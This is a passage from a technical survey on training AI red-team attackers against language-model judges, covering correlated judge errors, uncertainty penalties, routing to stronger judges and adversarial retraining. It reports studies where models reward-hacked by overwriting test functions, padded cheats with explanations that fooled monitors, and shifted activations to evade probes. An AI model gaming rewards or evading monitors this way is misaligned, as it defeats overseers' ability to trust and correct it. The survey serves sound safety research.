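Similarly, an attacker in training learns to abandon real attacks that every judge misses. If no judge recognises a certain kind of privacy leak, for example, attempts that cause one get no reward, and training favours any attempt in the group that does score. The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker gets no reward for declining to attack, but it can switch to attacks that the panel recognises. The attack success rate might even rise as it does.

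When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", chat models trained with single strict judges correctly named at least 90% of the capitals they had previously declined to name. Their overall accuracy and abstention rates hadn't revealed the loss of these answers. An attacker might likewise still be able to write attacks it has stopped producing, but they wouldn't appear in its normal output. Yue and Vance recommend scoring the untrained model's confident answers with the judge and counting rejections by type of question. A red team could score known real attacks the same way and count rejections by class.

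The study also measured how much of the effect of false positives on the training questions carried over to new ones. The figure was only about 9% when one judge accepted wrong answers that the others rejected, but 26% when the measure also included mistakes the judges shared. Much of the difference came from features that a model can recognise on a new question, such as the form of the answer. A panel may therefore remove the mistakes that would have carried over least and keep those that carry over most.

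### Making the errors differ

Choosing judges from different model families has only a small measured benefit. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs all crossed family lines, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, so some pairings are better than others. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation, preferably on the attacker's own outputs and again as training changes them.

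The evidence for varying the training data is stronger, at least for pretraining, where Eisenstein's group measured modest gains. It seems plausible that safety classifiers fine-tuned on different kinds of harm, with labels from different people, would share fewer errors than copies trained on one dataset, but none of these four studies tested that.

Giving a judge different evidence had a larger effect. Yue and Vance showed one of their judges the correct answer alongside the model's answer. At the strict setting, its excess gap between former and present-day states, again measured against random rejections, fell from 61 percentage points to zero for Qwen and from 50 to 22 for Llama. The uncertainty is wide, but the judge also no longer needed to be so strict, since at its normal threshold it taught the models to abstain without losing any of the capitals. A red-team judge could get similar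 help from a log of what the target did, such as the files it opened or the messages it sent. A reply that falsely claims to have leaked a file would then fool only the judges that see just the text. This benefit is plausible but has not been measured for attacker training.

Exact checks can differ most from language-model judges because they don't rely on a model's judgment of what a correct answer looks like. Models trained with the answer key refused at most 2% of the questions about former-state capitals. But exact checks can also make systematic errors. On another set of questions, the key listed so few accepted wordings that it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Llama then learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and in four of six Qwen runs the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

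## Estimating uncertainty and putting it in the reward

Disagreement among a panel's judges doesn't reveal the errors they share, and measuring it takes several judges. Developers can also estimate how uncertain a single judge is. When the uncertainty is high, they can lower the reward, weaken the update or discard the attempt. None of the work below trained an attacker. Most of the estimators come from training chat models on human preferences, and the most useful experiments on handling doubtful outputs come from a coding task.

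### Why a judge can be unsure

A judge might score a reply at 0.5 because its training data contained nothing similar, because people would split evenly on the case, or because its verdict changes from run to run and averages 0.5. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) separates the first two. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, while data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, which no amount of data removes.

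| Source of uncertainty | Example | Do more training labels help? | Do more judges help? | Do more runs of one judge help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | A reply in a language missing from the judge's training data | Yes, if they cover such cases | Only if the judges have different gaps | No |
| People disagree | A limerick that half of the labellers find abusive | No, they only measure the split better | No | No |
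| Noise between runs | The same reply scores 0.3, then 0.7 | Not directly | Yes, by averaging | Yes, by averaging |

A clearer definition of failure can settle some of the cases people disagree on, for example by stating whether useless instructions count. Until then, a penalty for uncertainty caused by this disagreement will keep steering the attacker away from borderline harms, whereas a penalty for uncertainty from missing training data should shrink as labels come in.

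### The judge's own probability

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least compute is the probability that a language-model judge gives to its own verdict. For a yes/no question, the developer can read the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens or ask the judge to state a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on the other.

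Whether the judge's stated probabilities or its token probabilities work better depends on the judge and the task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them on 490 pairs of answers, with the judge estimating the chance that answer A would win. The average gap between the estimate and how often A won was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. But even among the stated probabilities, where the average was 0.69, A won only 46% of the time.

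Token probabilities can also fail to distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to write its verdict in a structured format. On three Qwen3.5 judges, they separated correct verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts usually came with more confidence than right ones. *VERDI* instead breaks each verdict into smaller checks and measures how well the judge's written reasoning supports the result. This needs no extra calls and raised the AUC to between 0.56 and 0.70 on the same judges, which is still a weak basis for a reward. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses linear probes on the judge's activations instead.

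There is a further problem if the reward is already the judge's probability $p$. Suppose the developer subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance of a yes/no outcome:

$$R = p - \lambda\,p(1-p)$$

For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $R$ rises whenever $p$ rises, so the penalty changes the gaps between rewards but not the ranking of attempts. It adds no information. Correcting a wrong ranking requires an uncertainty estimate based on something other than the score.

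A developer can estimate a judge's uncertainty by running it several times on the same output, using the average as the score and the spread as the uncertainty. If seven runs out of ten return "yes", the score is 0.7, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 0.14. Repeated sampling also works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, which is why one method covered in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) takes ten samples.

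Sampling the judge ten times per attempt requires ten times as many calls, or 24,000 for a training run with 2,400 attempts. Repeated sampling also measures only the noise between runs, so if a judge wrongly returns "yes" all ten times, the estimated uncertainty is zero.

### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement shows which of its predictions are wrong. They trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All the members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each had a different randomly initialized final layer and trained on a different random half of the data.

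Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. With 4,096 labels, a reward model trained on the comparisons the ensemble disagreed about most was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparisons with predictions closest to 50/50 didn't help either. Gleave and Irving suspect that people disagree about many of those comparisons, so another label adds little information.

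To test the uncertainty estimates directly, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate exactly how wrong each prediction was. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in error.

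The ensemble's probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated on average. A judge can therefore be well calibrated even if its uncertainty gives little indication of which verdicts are wrong. The study covers one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact correlation may differ in other settings. Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation to models fine-tuned from the same starting point being too alike. This fits the gains that Eisenstein and colleagues later got by varying the pretraining seed.

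### Several adapters on one model

Two methods from 2024 tried to get a usable estimate without storing several full reward models. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, used low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices that fine-tune a model while its original weights stay fixed. For adapter $n$, a layer with original weights $W_0$ computes

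$$z_{\text{out}} = (W_0 + B_n A_n)\, z_{\text{in}}$$

where $A_n$ and $B_n$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W_0$. Five adapters on one base model give five scores for each output, and their standard deviation $u$ is the uncertainty. Adapters that differed only in their random starting values turned out too similar, so the researchers added a training term that pushes their $A_n$ matrices in different directions.

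The method, UP-RLHF, then trains the chat model on

$$R = \bar{r} - \beta\,(u - \bar{u})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\bar{u}$ is the average uncertainty of the outputs seen so far. Outputs with above-average uncertainty lose reward, and the others gain a little. Apart from that centring, this is the variance-penalised mean with a standard deviation in place of the variance.

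In the main experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to summarise forum posts, with a 6-billion-parameter gold model used in place of people. Training on the adapters' mean score still produced overoptimisation, but adding the penalty eliminated it over four random seeds. Calibration improved much less. On a 7-billion-parameter reward model, five diverse adapters had a calibration error of 0.485, compared with 0.515 for full fine-tuning, and on a smaller model the difference was negligible.

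Zhai and colleagues also noticed that the penalised model scored lower on the reward model used to train it. They suggest that the penalty kept it away from unfamiliar outputs, both good and bad, and list excessive caution as a limitation. The adapters save memory, since they amounted to 1.25% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights. They save less computing time because every output still has to be scored with all five adapters.

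### Distance in the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Let $e$ be the list of numbers that its encoder produces for an output. The researchers assume that the encoder is good and that most of the uncertainty lies in the linear head, which has learned only from the preference data. An output is then uncertain if its $e$ points in a direction that the preference data rarely covered:

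$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}, \qquad U = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

The sum runs over all answers in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale.

For example, suppose that $e$ contains two numbers, all 99 training answers have $e = (1, 0)$, and $\lambda = b = 1$. Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new output at $(1, 0)$ gets an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, while one at $(0, 1)$ gets 1. No training answer points in the second output's direction, so the reward model has no basis for scoring it.

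The developer computes $M^{-1}$ once. Each estimate then takes about $d^2$ multiplications, where $d$ is the length of $e$, which is negligible compared with running the reward model. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real model the formula is a heuristic that needs testing.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 7-billion-parameter models with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As training progressed, the distance rose along with the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. Disagreement among three reward models with 3 billion parameters tracked that gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five didn't help.

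They then trained chat models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the answers. On summaries, subtracting the distance from each output's reward beat ordinary training, with 50% wins and 30% losses. The result was closer on a dialogue dataset, with 33.5% wins and 27% losses.

The paper argues that a separate penalty for each output is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst about every output at once, even when no single set of head weights could be that wrong about all of them. Its main proposal instead finds the one plausible set of weights that is worst for the model's outputs on average. On summaries, this method beat the per-output penalty by 67% to 30%. But it also used good reference answers, and it beat a version without them by 74% to 17%, so some of its advantage over the per-output penalty may come from the references.

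For red teaming, the method works only on a judge whose internals the developer can read. It also can't flag a false positive that the encoder represents as an ordinary success, because that representation lies close to the training data.

Later work has mostly varied what the distance or spread refers to. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance from the starting model's outputs instead of from the preference data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common estimators, including ensembles and Bayesian methods, using the same test procedure. It separately counts confident errors, where the reward model ranks two answers wrongly even though their uncertainty intervals don't overlap. The model's size and starting point mattered most. The paper concludes that most earlier work could have done better, especially by starting from a model already tuned for scoring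 answers. For a developer, this suggests getting a better judge before choosing an elaborate estimator.

### Subtract, shrink or drop

A developer with an uncertainty estimate $u$ for an attempt can use it at different points in the GRPO update.

| Action | What changes | Effect on a high-scoring but uncertain attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | The reward becomes $r - \lambda u$ | It may fall below the group mean, and training then discourages it |
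| Shrink | A weight below 1 multiplies its advantage | Training still encourages it, but less |
| Drop | The attempt leaves the update | Training neither encourages nor discourages it directly |

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens without any of these. A user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a good answer 8 and a long, repetitive one 20, which raises the mean score of the group of four answers to 9. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so one unreliable score causes training to make the good answer less likely.

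Their method shrinks the update. The reward model predicts a range of plausible rewards instead of a single number, and a set of held-out examples determines how wide the range must be to contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Outputs with wide ranges get less weight. A simple weight of this type is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + u^2}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the spread of true quality within the group. If $\sigma_s$ is 0.2, an attempt with an uncertainty of 0.03 keeps 98% of its advantage and one with an uncertainty of 0.25 keeps 39%.

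Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. The coverage guarantee assumes that new outputs are statistically similar to the held-out ones. Training breaks this assumption, so the ranges may become too narrow just as the judge becomes less reliable.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when the model is uncertain or when human preferences disagree. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in a simple grid world, not with language models.

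### Penalties and screening during training

The best comparison of subtracting with dropping involves monitors, which are classifiers used to detect cheating during training. A monitor estimates whether an output is a cheat, not how unsure a judge is, but the mechanics are the same because a second signal determines how much of the reward to trust.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function used to test its code. They used two kinds of monitor, a probe on the model's activations and a language-model judge, and ran each setup with ten random seeds. When they only penalized flagged outputs, most runs still ended with the model cheating.

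Accuracy measured before training poorly predicted how well a judge worked during training. Four language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training and prevented more cheating. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors that had scored as well or better before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors the way it exploits a real monitor's bias.

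The judge was more likely to miss a cheat that came with explanations or apparent evidence that the work was sound. The model wrote more text of this kind when it trained against the judge. In three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Much of what fooled the training judge therefore also fooled the others.

Whether a penalty works depends partly on its size. A cheat earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5, after a deduction of 3, if the monitor caught it. If the monitor is 90% accurate and its errors are random, cheating earns 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, after allowing for failed solutions and false alarms. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and honesty earns 0.65, so the penalty would have to be larger.

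Stronger and more frequent penalties prevented more cheating, but when the monitor was a probe, they also led the model to shift its internal activations so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers. An uncertainty penalty is also proportional to an estimate, so an attacker might learn to lower that estimate without finding more real failures.

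Screening, which drops flagged outputs from the update, prevented that shift completely for probes. The model could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. For language-model judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier experiment in a similar environment, found a clearer trade-off, though with only three seeds per setup. Cheating took over in four screened runs but only one penalised run. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced the model's programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did. The judge's accuracy at spotting cheats fell from 67% on held-out examples to about 50% in training. The penalty still helped because the judge flagged 85% to 95% of the cheats, along with many honest answers.

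*Steering RL Training* also describes two ways that dropping can fail. If the monitor discards half of a batch, any cheat that gets through has more influence on the update. Even with a perfect monitor, cheating rose to 0.9% under screening because the model kept learning related habits that the monitor didn't flag.

Cheating was also less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics, where harder problems led to more answers that fooled the judge. This suggests that attackers trained against robust targets, which are harder to break, are more likely to learn to fool the judge instead.

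### New attacks are the uncertain ones

Penalizing attempts that the judge is uncertain about can suppress the attacker's most valuable ones. The attacker is meant to find failures that developers don't know about, and the judge's training data is least likely to cover those. A chat model usually loses little from such a penalty, because it has plenty of good familiar answers to choose from.

Suppose a new kind of attack scores 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a familiar one scores 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

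| Reward | New attack | Familiar attack | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.60 | 0.55 | New |
| Minus one standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.52 | Familiar |
| Minus a tenth of a standard deviation | 0.575 | 0.547 | New |

The order flips when the multiplier exceeds 0.05/0.22, or about 0.23. If these two attempts were a whole GRPO group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 however small the gap between their rewards. A multiplier of 0.22 would then reinforce the new attack and one of 0.24 would discourage it just as strongly, though few developers could justify choosing one value over the other.

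Even a developer who isn't risk-averse has good reason to be cautious, because an attacker makes thousands of attempts, and the high scores among the uncertain ones are disproportionately overestimates. Suppose new kinds of attack have true scores averaging 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Combining that with a measured score of 0.60 ± 0.25 gives a best estimate of about 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.54 for the familiar attack. For best-of-$n$ sampling, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score before picking the highest, because a reward model is reliable only on typical outputs. Mistakes do even more harm in training, because each false positive makes similar ones more likely.

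Red teams have reason to favor exploration, because a tenth example of a known weakness is worth little, while an example of a new one may lead to a fix. A wrong lead takes a reviewer only a few minutes to check. Penalizing uncertainty can also prolong it, because if the attacker stops writing unfamiliar attacks, nobody labels any, and the judge's uncertainty about them remains. Some developers of reward models therefore add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. Adding one standard deviation would give the new attack 0.85 and the familiar one 0.58. This seems dangerous when training an attacker, because text that merely confuses the judge would also earn the bonus.

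Shrinking the update is a compromise. With the weights worked out earlier, the new attack would keep 39% of its advantage, so training would still move towards it, but more slowly. If the attack is a false positive, this only delays the problem.

A better compromise is probably to leave an attempt out of the update if its uncertainty exceeds a limit, say 0.15, and save it for a stronger judge or a person to review. A reward of zero would discourage the attacker from making similar attempts, which is why Liu and colleagues also leave unmeasured attempts out of the update.

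This arrangement also has drawbacks. If most of the attempts in a group are uncertain, few remain to learn from, and reviewers may not keep up. The attacker also won't pursue a promising new attack until someone has confirmed it, so slow reviews slow exploration. Confident errors never reach the reviewers, because the limit applies only to verdicts that the estimator marks as doubtful. Reviewing a small random sample of the confident successes as well would show how common those errors are.

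## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge and retraining on the answers

Instead of lowering the reward when a cheap judge is unsure, a developer can route the case to a stronger judge or a person, and later train the cheap judge on the answers. Routing only helps if the cheap judge tends to be unsure when it is wrong. In an experiment that trained chat models to be safer, a cheap judge confidently passed ten replies that a human audit labelled harmful, and the strongest language models caught only one of them.

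### The cost of a second opinion

A routing rule needs a confidence score and a threshold. If the judge gives a probability $p$ that an attempt succeeded, its confidence is $c = \max(p, 1-p)$. The cheap judge's verdict stands if $c$ is at or above the threshold $\tau$, and the stronger judge decides the other cases. If the rule routes a share $q$ of the attempts, then

$$\text{cost} = k_{\text{cheap}} + q\,k_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a_{\text{kept}} + q\,a_{\text{routed}}$$

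Here $k$ is the cost of one verdict, $a_{\text{kept}}$ is the cheap judge's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $a_{\text{routed}}$ is the strong judge's accuracy on the cases it receives. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured for Jev and Claude Opus 4.8, routing 20% of attempts to Opus would take an average of 0.9 seconds per attempt, a quarter of the time Opus would need to judge every attempt.

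Improving the strong judge raises accuracy only on the cases sent to it. If the weaker judge decides 80% of the cases and is right on 95% of those, even a perfect strong judge can't raise overall accuracy above 96%.

Human reviewers are slower. At two minutes per case, one reviewer would take 16 hours to get through 20% of a run of 2,400 attempts. By then the attacker has changed, so human labels are more useful for retraining the judge later than for the current update.

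According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a key property of a cheap judge is that it asks for guidance when needed. The paper also warns that general-purpose language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

### Routing by uncertainty or at random

If the strong judge is better on average, sending it any cases will help, so routing by uncertainty should be compared with routing at random. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this baseline in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers to the same prompt. Its uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from the training data, much like the last-layer distance described earlier. They sent pairs whose uncertainty was above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

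The table shows results on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose answer pairs differ subtly in content and misleadingly in style.

| Share of pairs routed | Accuracy, uncertain pairs routed | Accuracy, random pairs routed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 brought 69% of the improvement available from sending them all, while sending random pairs brought 45%. But DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, a second benchmark, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 43% of the extra time needed to send them all, compared with 25% for random pairs. An estimate of the extra time based on the strong judge's average is therefore too low.

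Most of the gain came from mathematics and code. On RewardBench's safety questions, random routing did better than uncertainty routing when both methods routed the same share of the pairs, at either 24% or 42%. Uncertainty routing did better on RM-Bench's safety questions. The reward model was already about as accurate as DeepSeek-R1 on both sets of safety questions, so routing could not improve accuracy much.

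Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model using groups of four answers. An answer's advantage was its average margin over the other three, and each margin came from either the reward model or DeepSeek-R1. Sending 18% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, selected by uncertainty, gave a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Random selection gave 28.5%, the reward model alone gave 28.1%, and the untrained model scored 24.5%. These gains are small, and none was measured in red teaming.

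Comparing pairs would also require more calls to the strong judge during attacker training than scoring single attempts. A group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs, so sending 20% of them to the strong judge takes 5.6 calls on average, compared with 1.6 for single attempts. The method also treats the preferences of DeepSeek-R1, the strong judge, as nearly certain, so a mistake in them can have a large effect on the update.

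### A guarantee for the confident verdicts

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold in a way that comes with a statistical guarantee. The developer picks a maximum rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and an acceptable risk $\delta$ that an unlucky calibration sample produces a bad threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold then satisfies

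$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c \ge \tau) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

To find the threshold, the developer collects several hundred cases with human labels and starts with a very strict value, such as 0.999. Among the cases that pass, the developer counts the judge's disagreements with people and calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before this upper limit exceeds $\alpha$. For example, if the judge disagreed with people on 10 of 200 confident cases, the observed rate would be 5%. With $\delta = 0.1$, the upper limit would be about 7.6%, so the threshold would fail a 5% target.

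This margin makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases from Chatbot Arena, which collects people's preferences between chatbot answers, and aimed for 85% agreement. When they took the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the calibration cases, GPT-4 met the target on new cases in 54% of 1,000 random splits. Their full method met it in 91%.

The full method used a cascade that started with Mistral-7B and sent uncertain cases to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4 if they were still uncertain. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the final verdicts. The cascade left 37% of cases without a verdict because even GPT-4 was not confident enough. In attacker training, attack attempts without a verdict would have to go to human judges or be left out of the update.

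The judges' own probabilities were a poor measure of confidence, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with example preferences from a different annotator or a different set of cases, and averaged the results. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The repeated prompting also made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With a single prompt per judge, the cascade cost about two-thirds as much as GPT-4 alone and still covered 61% of cases.

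The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still met its target in over 90% of splits. But an attacker, unlike those chatbots, is trained against the judges, so its outputs can drift away from the calibration cases. The guarantee can then fail during training, for the same reason that a measured false positive rate does.

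Even without such a shift, agreement with people is the wrong quantity to control when successes are rare. Suppose 1,000 confident verdicts include 20 real successes, all correctly counted, and 50 false positives. The judge is right 95% of the time, but its precision is only 20/70, or 29%. A developer could control precision directly by calibrating only on attempts that the judge confidently counts as successes, but establishing 95% precision at $\delta = 0.1$ requires labels for at least 45 such attempts, with no errors by the judge.

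### Confident errors bypass the router

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains against a judge with a confidence threshold. Their judge was Jev, the commercial decision model from Liu and colleagues' study. They trained the target model to be safer, using one minus Jev's probability that a reply was harmful as the reward. The target could therefore exploit the judge by giving harmful replies that Jev missed.

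The threshold, $\tau = 0.93$, was the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. Unlike the rule in *Trust or Escalate*, this one has no margin for sampling error. Accuracy at the threshold was 95.9%, but with at most 100 examples, an observed error rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate of 8% or more.

Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev and two open safety classifiers on human-labeled replies. They set each judge's threshold so that it would route the 19.4% of cases where its confidence was lowest.

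| Judge | Harmful replies confidently passed (of 267) | Harmless replies confidently flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 33 | 1 |

Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and WildGuard passed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have confidently passed only about three of them. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 would have cut its confident misses from 11.2% of the harmful replies to 1.9%, but the router would have sent 63% of all replies to the stronger judge.

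### Share and amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Two held-out judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, identified harmful replies throughout training. The researchers used these verdicts to calculate how many harmful replies Jev had confidently passed, both as a share of all harmful replies and as a share of all replies to harmful requests.

These two measures can move in opposite directions. In one of the main Llama runs, harmful replies fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all replies to harmful requests. The amount that were harmful and confidently passed by Jev fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all those replies, while the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. The share rose because training reduced the harm Jev recognised faster than the harm it missed, though the rise alone might look like judge exploitation.

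The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward when measured by Qwen3Guard, with statistical significance in seven, and in 10 of the 11 when measured by gpt-oss. Other rewards did worse on Llama, as the table shows. Each cell uses Qwen3Guard's verdicts to compare the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward on harmful requests | Amount, first seed | Amount, second seed |
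|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's verdict as yes or no | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| Jev's probability, with doubtful replies routed to GPT-4o mini | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.65% → 2.27% |
| GPT-4o mini's yes or no for every reply | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% |

Only the two increases under Jev's yes-or-no reward were statistically significant. The two runs with those increases still lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so the problem would not have been visible from a benchmark score alone.

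One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward ignores small differences in probability. Suppose Jev assigns a 0.01 probability of harm to seven plain refusals and 0.05 to an eighth reply that is subtly harmful. With a cut-off at 0.5, all eight get the full reward and the model learns nothing from the group. With the probability as the reward, the subtly harmful reply gets an advantage of −2.65. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful requests had identical rewards under the yes-or-no version, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability version. Lee and colleagues also point to the larger reward differences in the yes-or-no groups whose rewards do vary, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation should remove most of that effect.

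The same reasoning suggests that probabilities would help in attacker training, because a false positive that scores 0.95 would rank below a real success that scores 0.99 in the same group. But the false positive would still rank far above ordinary failures, so probabilities would offer little protection when the target is robust and most groups contain no real success.

The yes-or-no result comes from only two runs of one model. In a later analysis, the increase was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, and gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those. The probability reward may also be unsafe with some judges. When WildGuard supplied the probabilities, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe did not change. The share that gpt-oss labelled unsafe rose in both runs, and in one the rise was significant, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the replies behind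 this increase began with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for, and Qwen3Guard labelled few of them unsafe.

### Asking stronger judges and people

The routed runs in the table used GPT-4o mini as the stronger judge and showed no clear safety gain. They also made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the model refused 49.7% and 39.3% at the end of the routed runs, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% without routing.

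To check the held-out judges, two people labelled 200 replies from late in two Llama runs with the probability reward. Of the 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful. The held-out judges therefore overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. This doesn't show that the downward trend was wrong, because the labels cover only late replies.

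The final labels identified ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite similarly found that fast language-model judges repeated over 85% of the most confident errors made by decision models.

The ten replies are weaker evidence than they first appear because the two annotators agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa of 0.21) and never both labeled any of the ten harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. The strong judges may have missed real harm or reasonably disagreed with that annotator about borderline replies. A stronger judge can't settle such cases until the developer defines harm more precisely.

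Stronger judges caught most of the harmful replies among the 40 in the sample that Jev was unsure about, but they also raised many false alarms. GPT-4o mini flagged seven of the nine harmful replies and 58% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the nine and 26% of the harmless ones. If these verdicts decided an attacker's reward, every flag would count as a successful attack, but by these figures only about 28% of GPT-4o mini's flags on routed cases would be correct, and 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

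### What changes when the attacker is the one training

An attacker benefits from the opposite error to the one Lee and colleagues studied, so it would look for harmless replies that Jev confidently calls harmful. The test before training found none among 1,342 harmless replies. That result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.22%. Against a target that fails on 0.2% of attempts, that rate could produce as many confident false successes as real ones.

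An attacker in training would also write unusual inputs that draw replies unlike those in the test. Jev does make false positives on narrower questions. In Liu and colleagues' study, it did so on about a fifth of the wrong-goal cases, though the study doesn't report Jev's confidence in those answers. No experiment has yet measured whether an attacker trained on Jev's probability finds confident false positives.

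### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

The labels from routed cases can also improve the weaker judge. In each round, the developer collects high-reward outputs on which the judges disagreed, obtains reference labels for them, and trains a new judge with these examples added. In the next round, the developer looks for outputs that fool the new judge.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, don't wait for ordinary training to expose such outputs. They train a separate model to fool one reward model, $R_1$, while a second one, $R_2$, gives the answer a low score:

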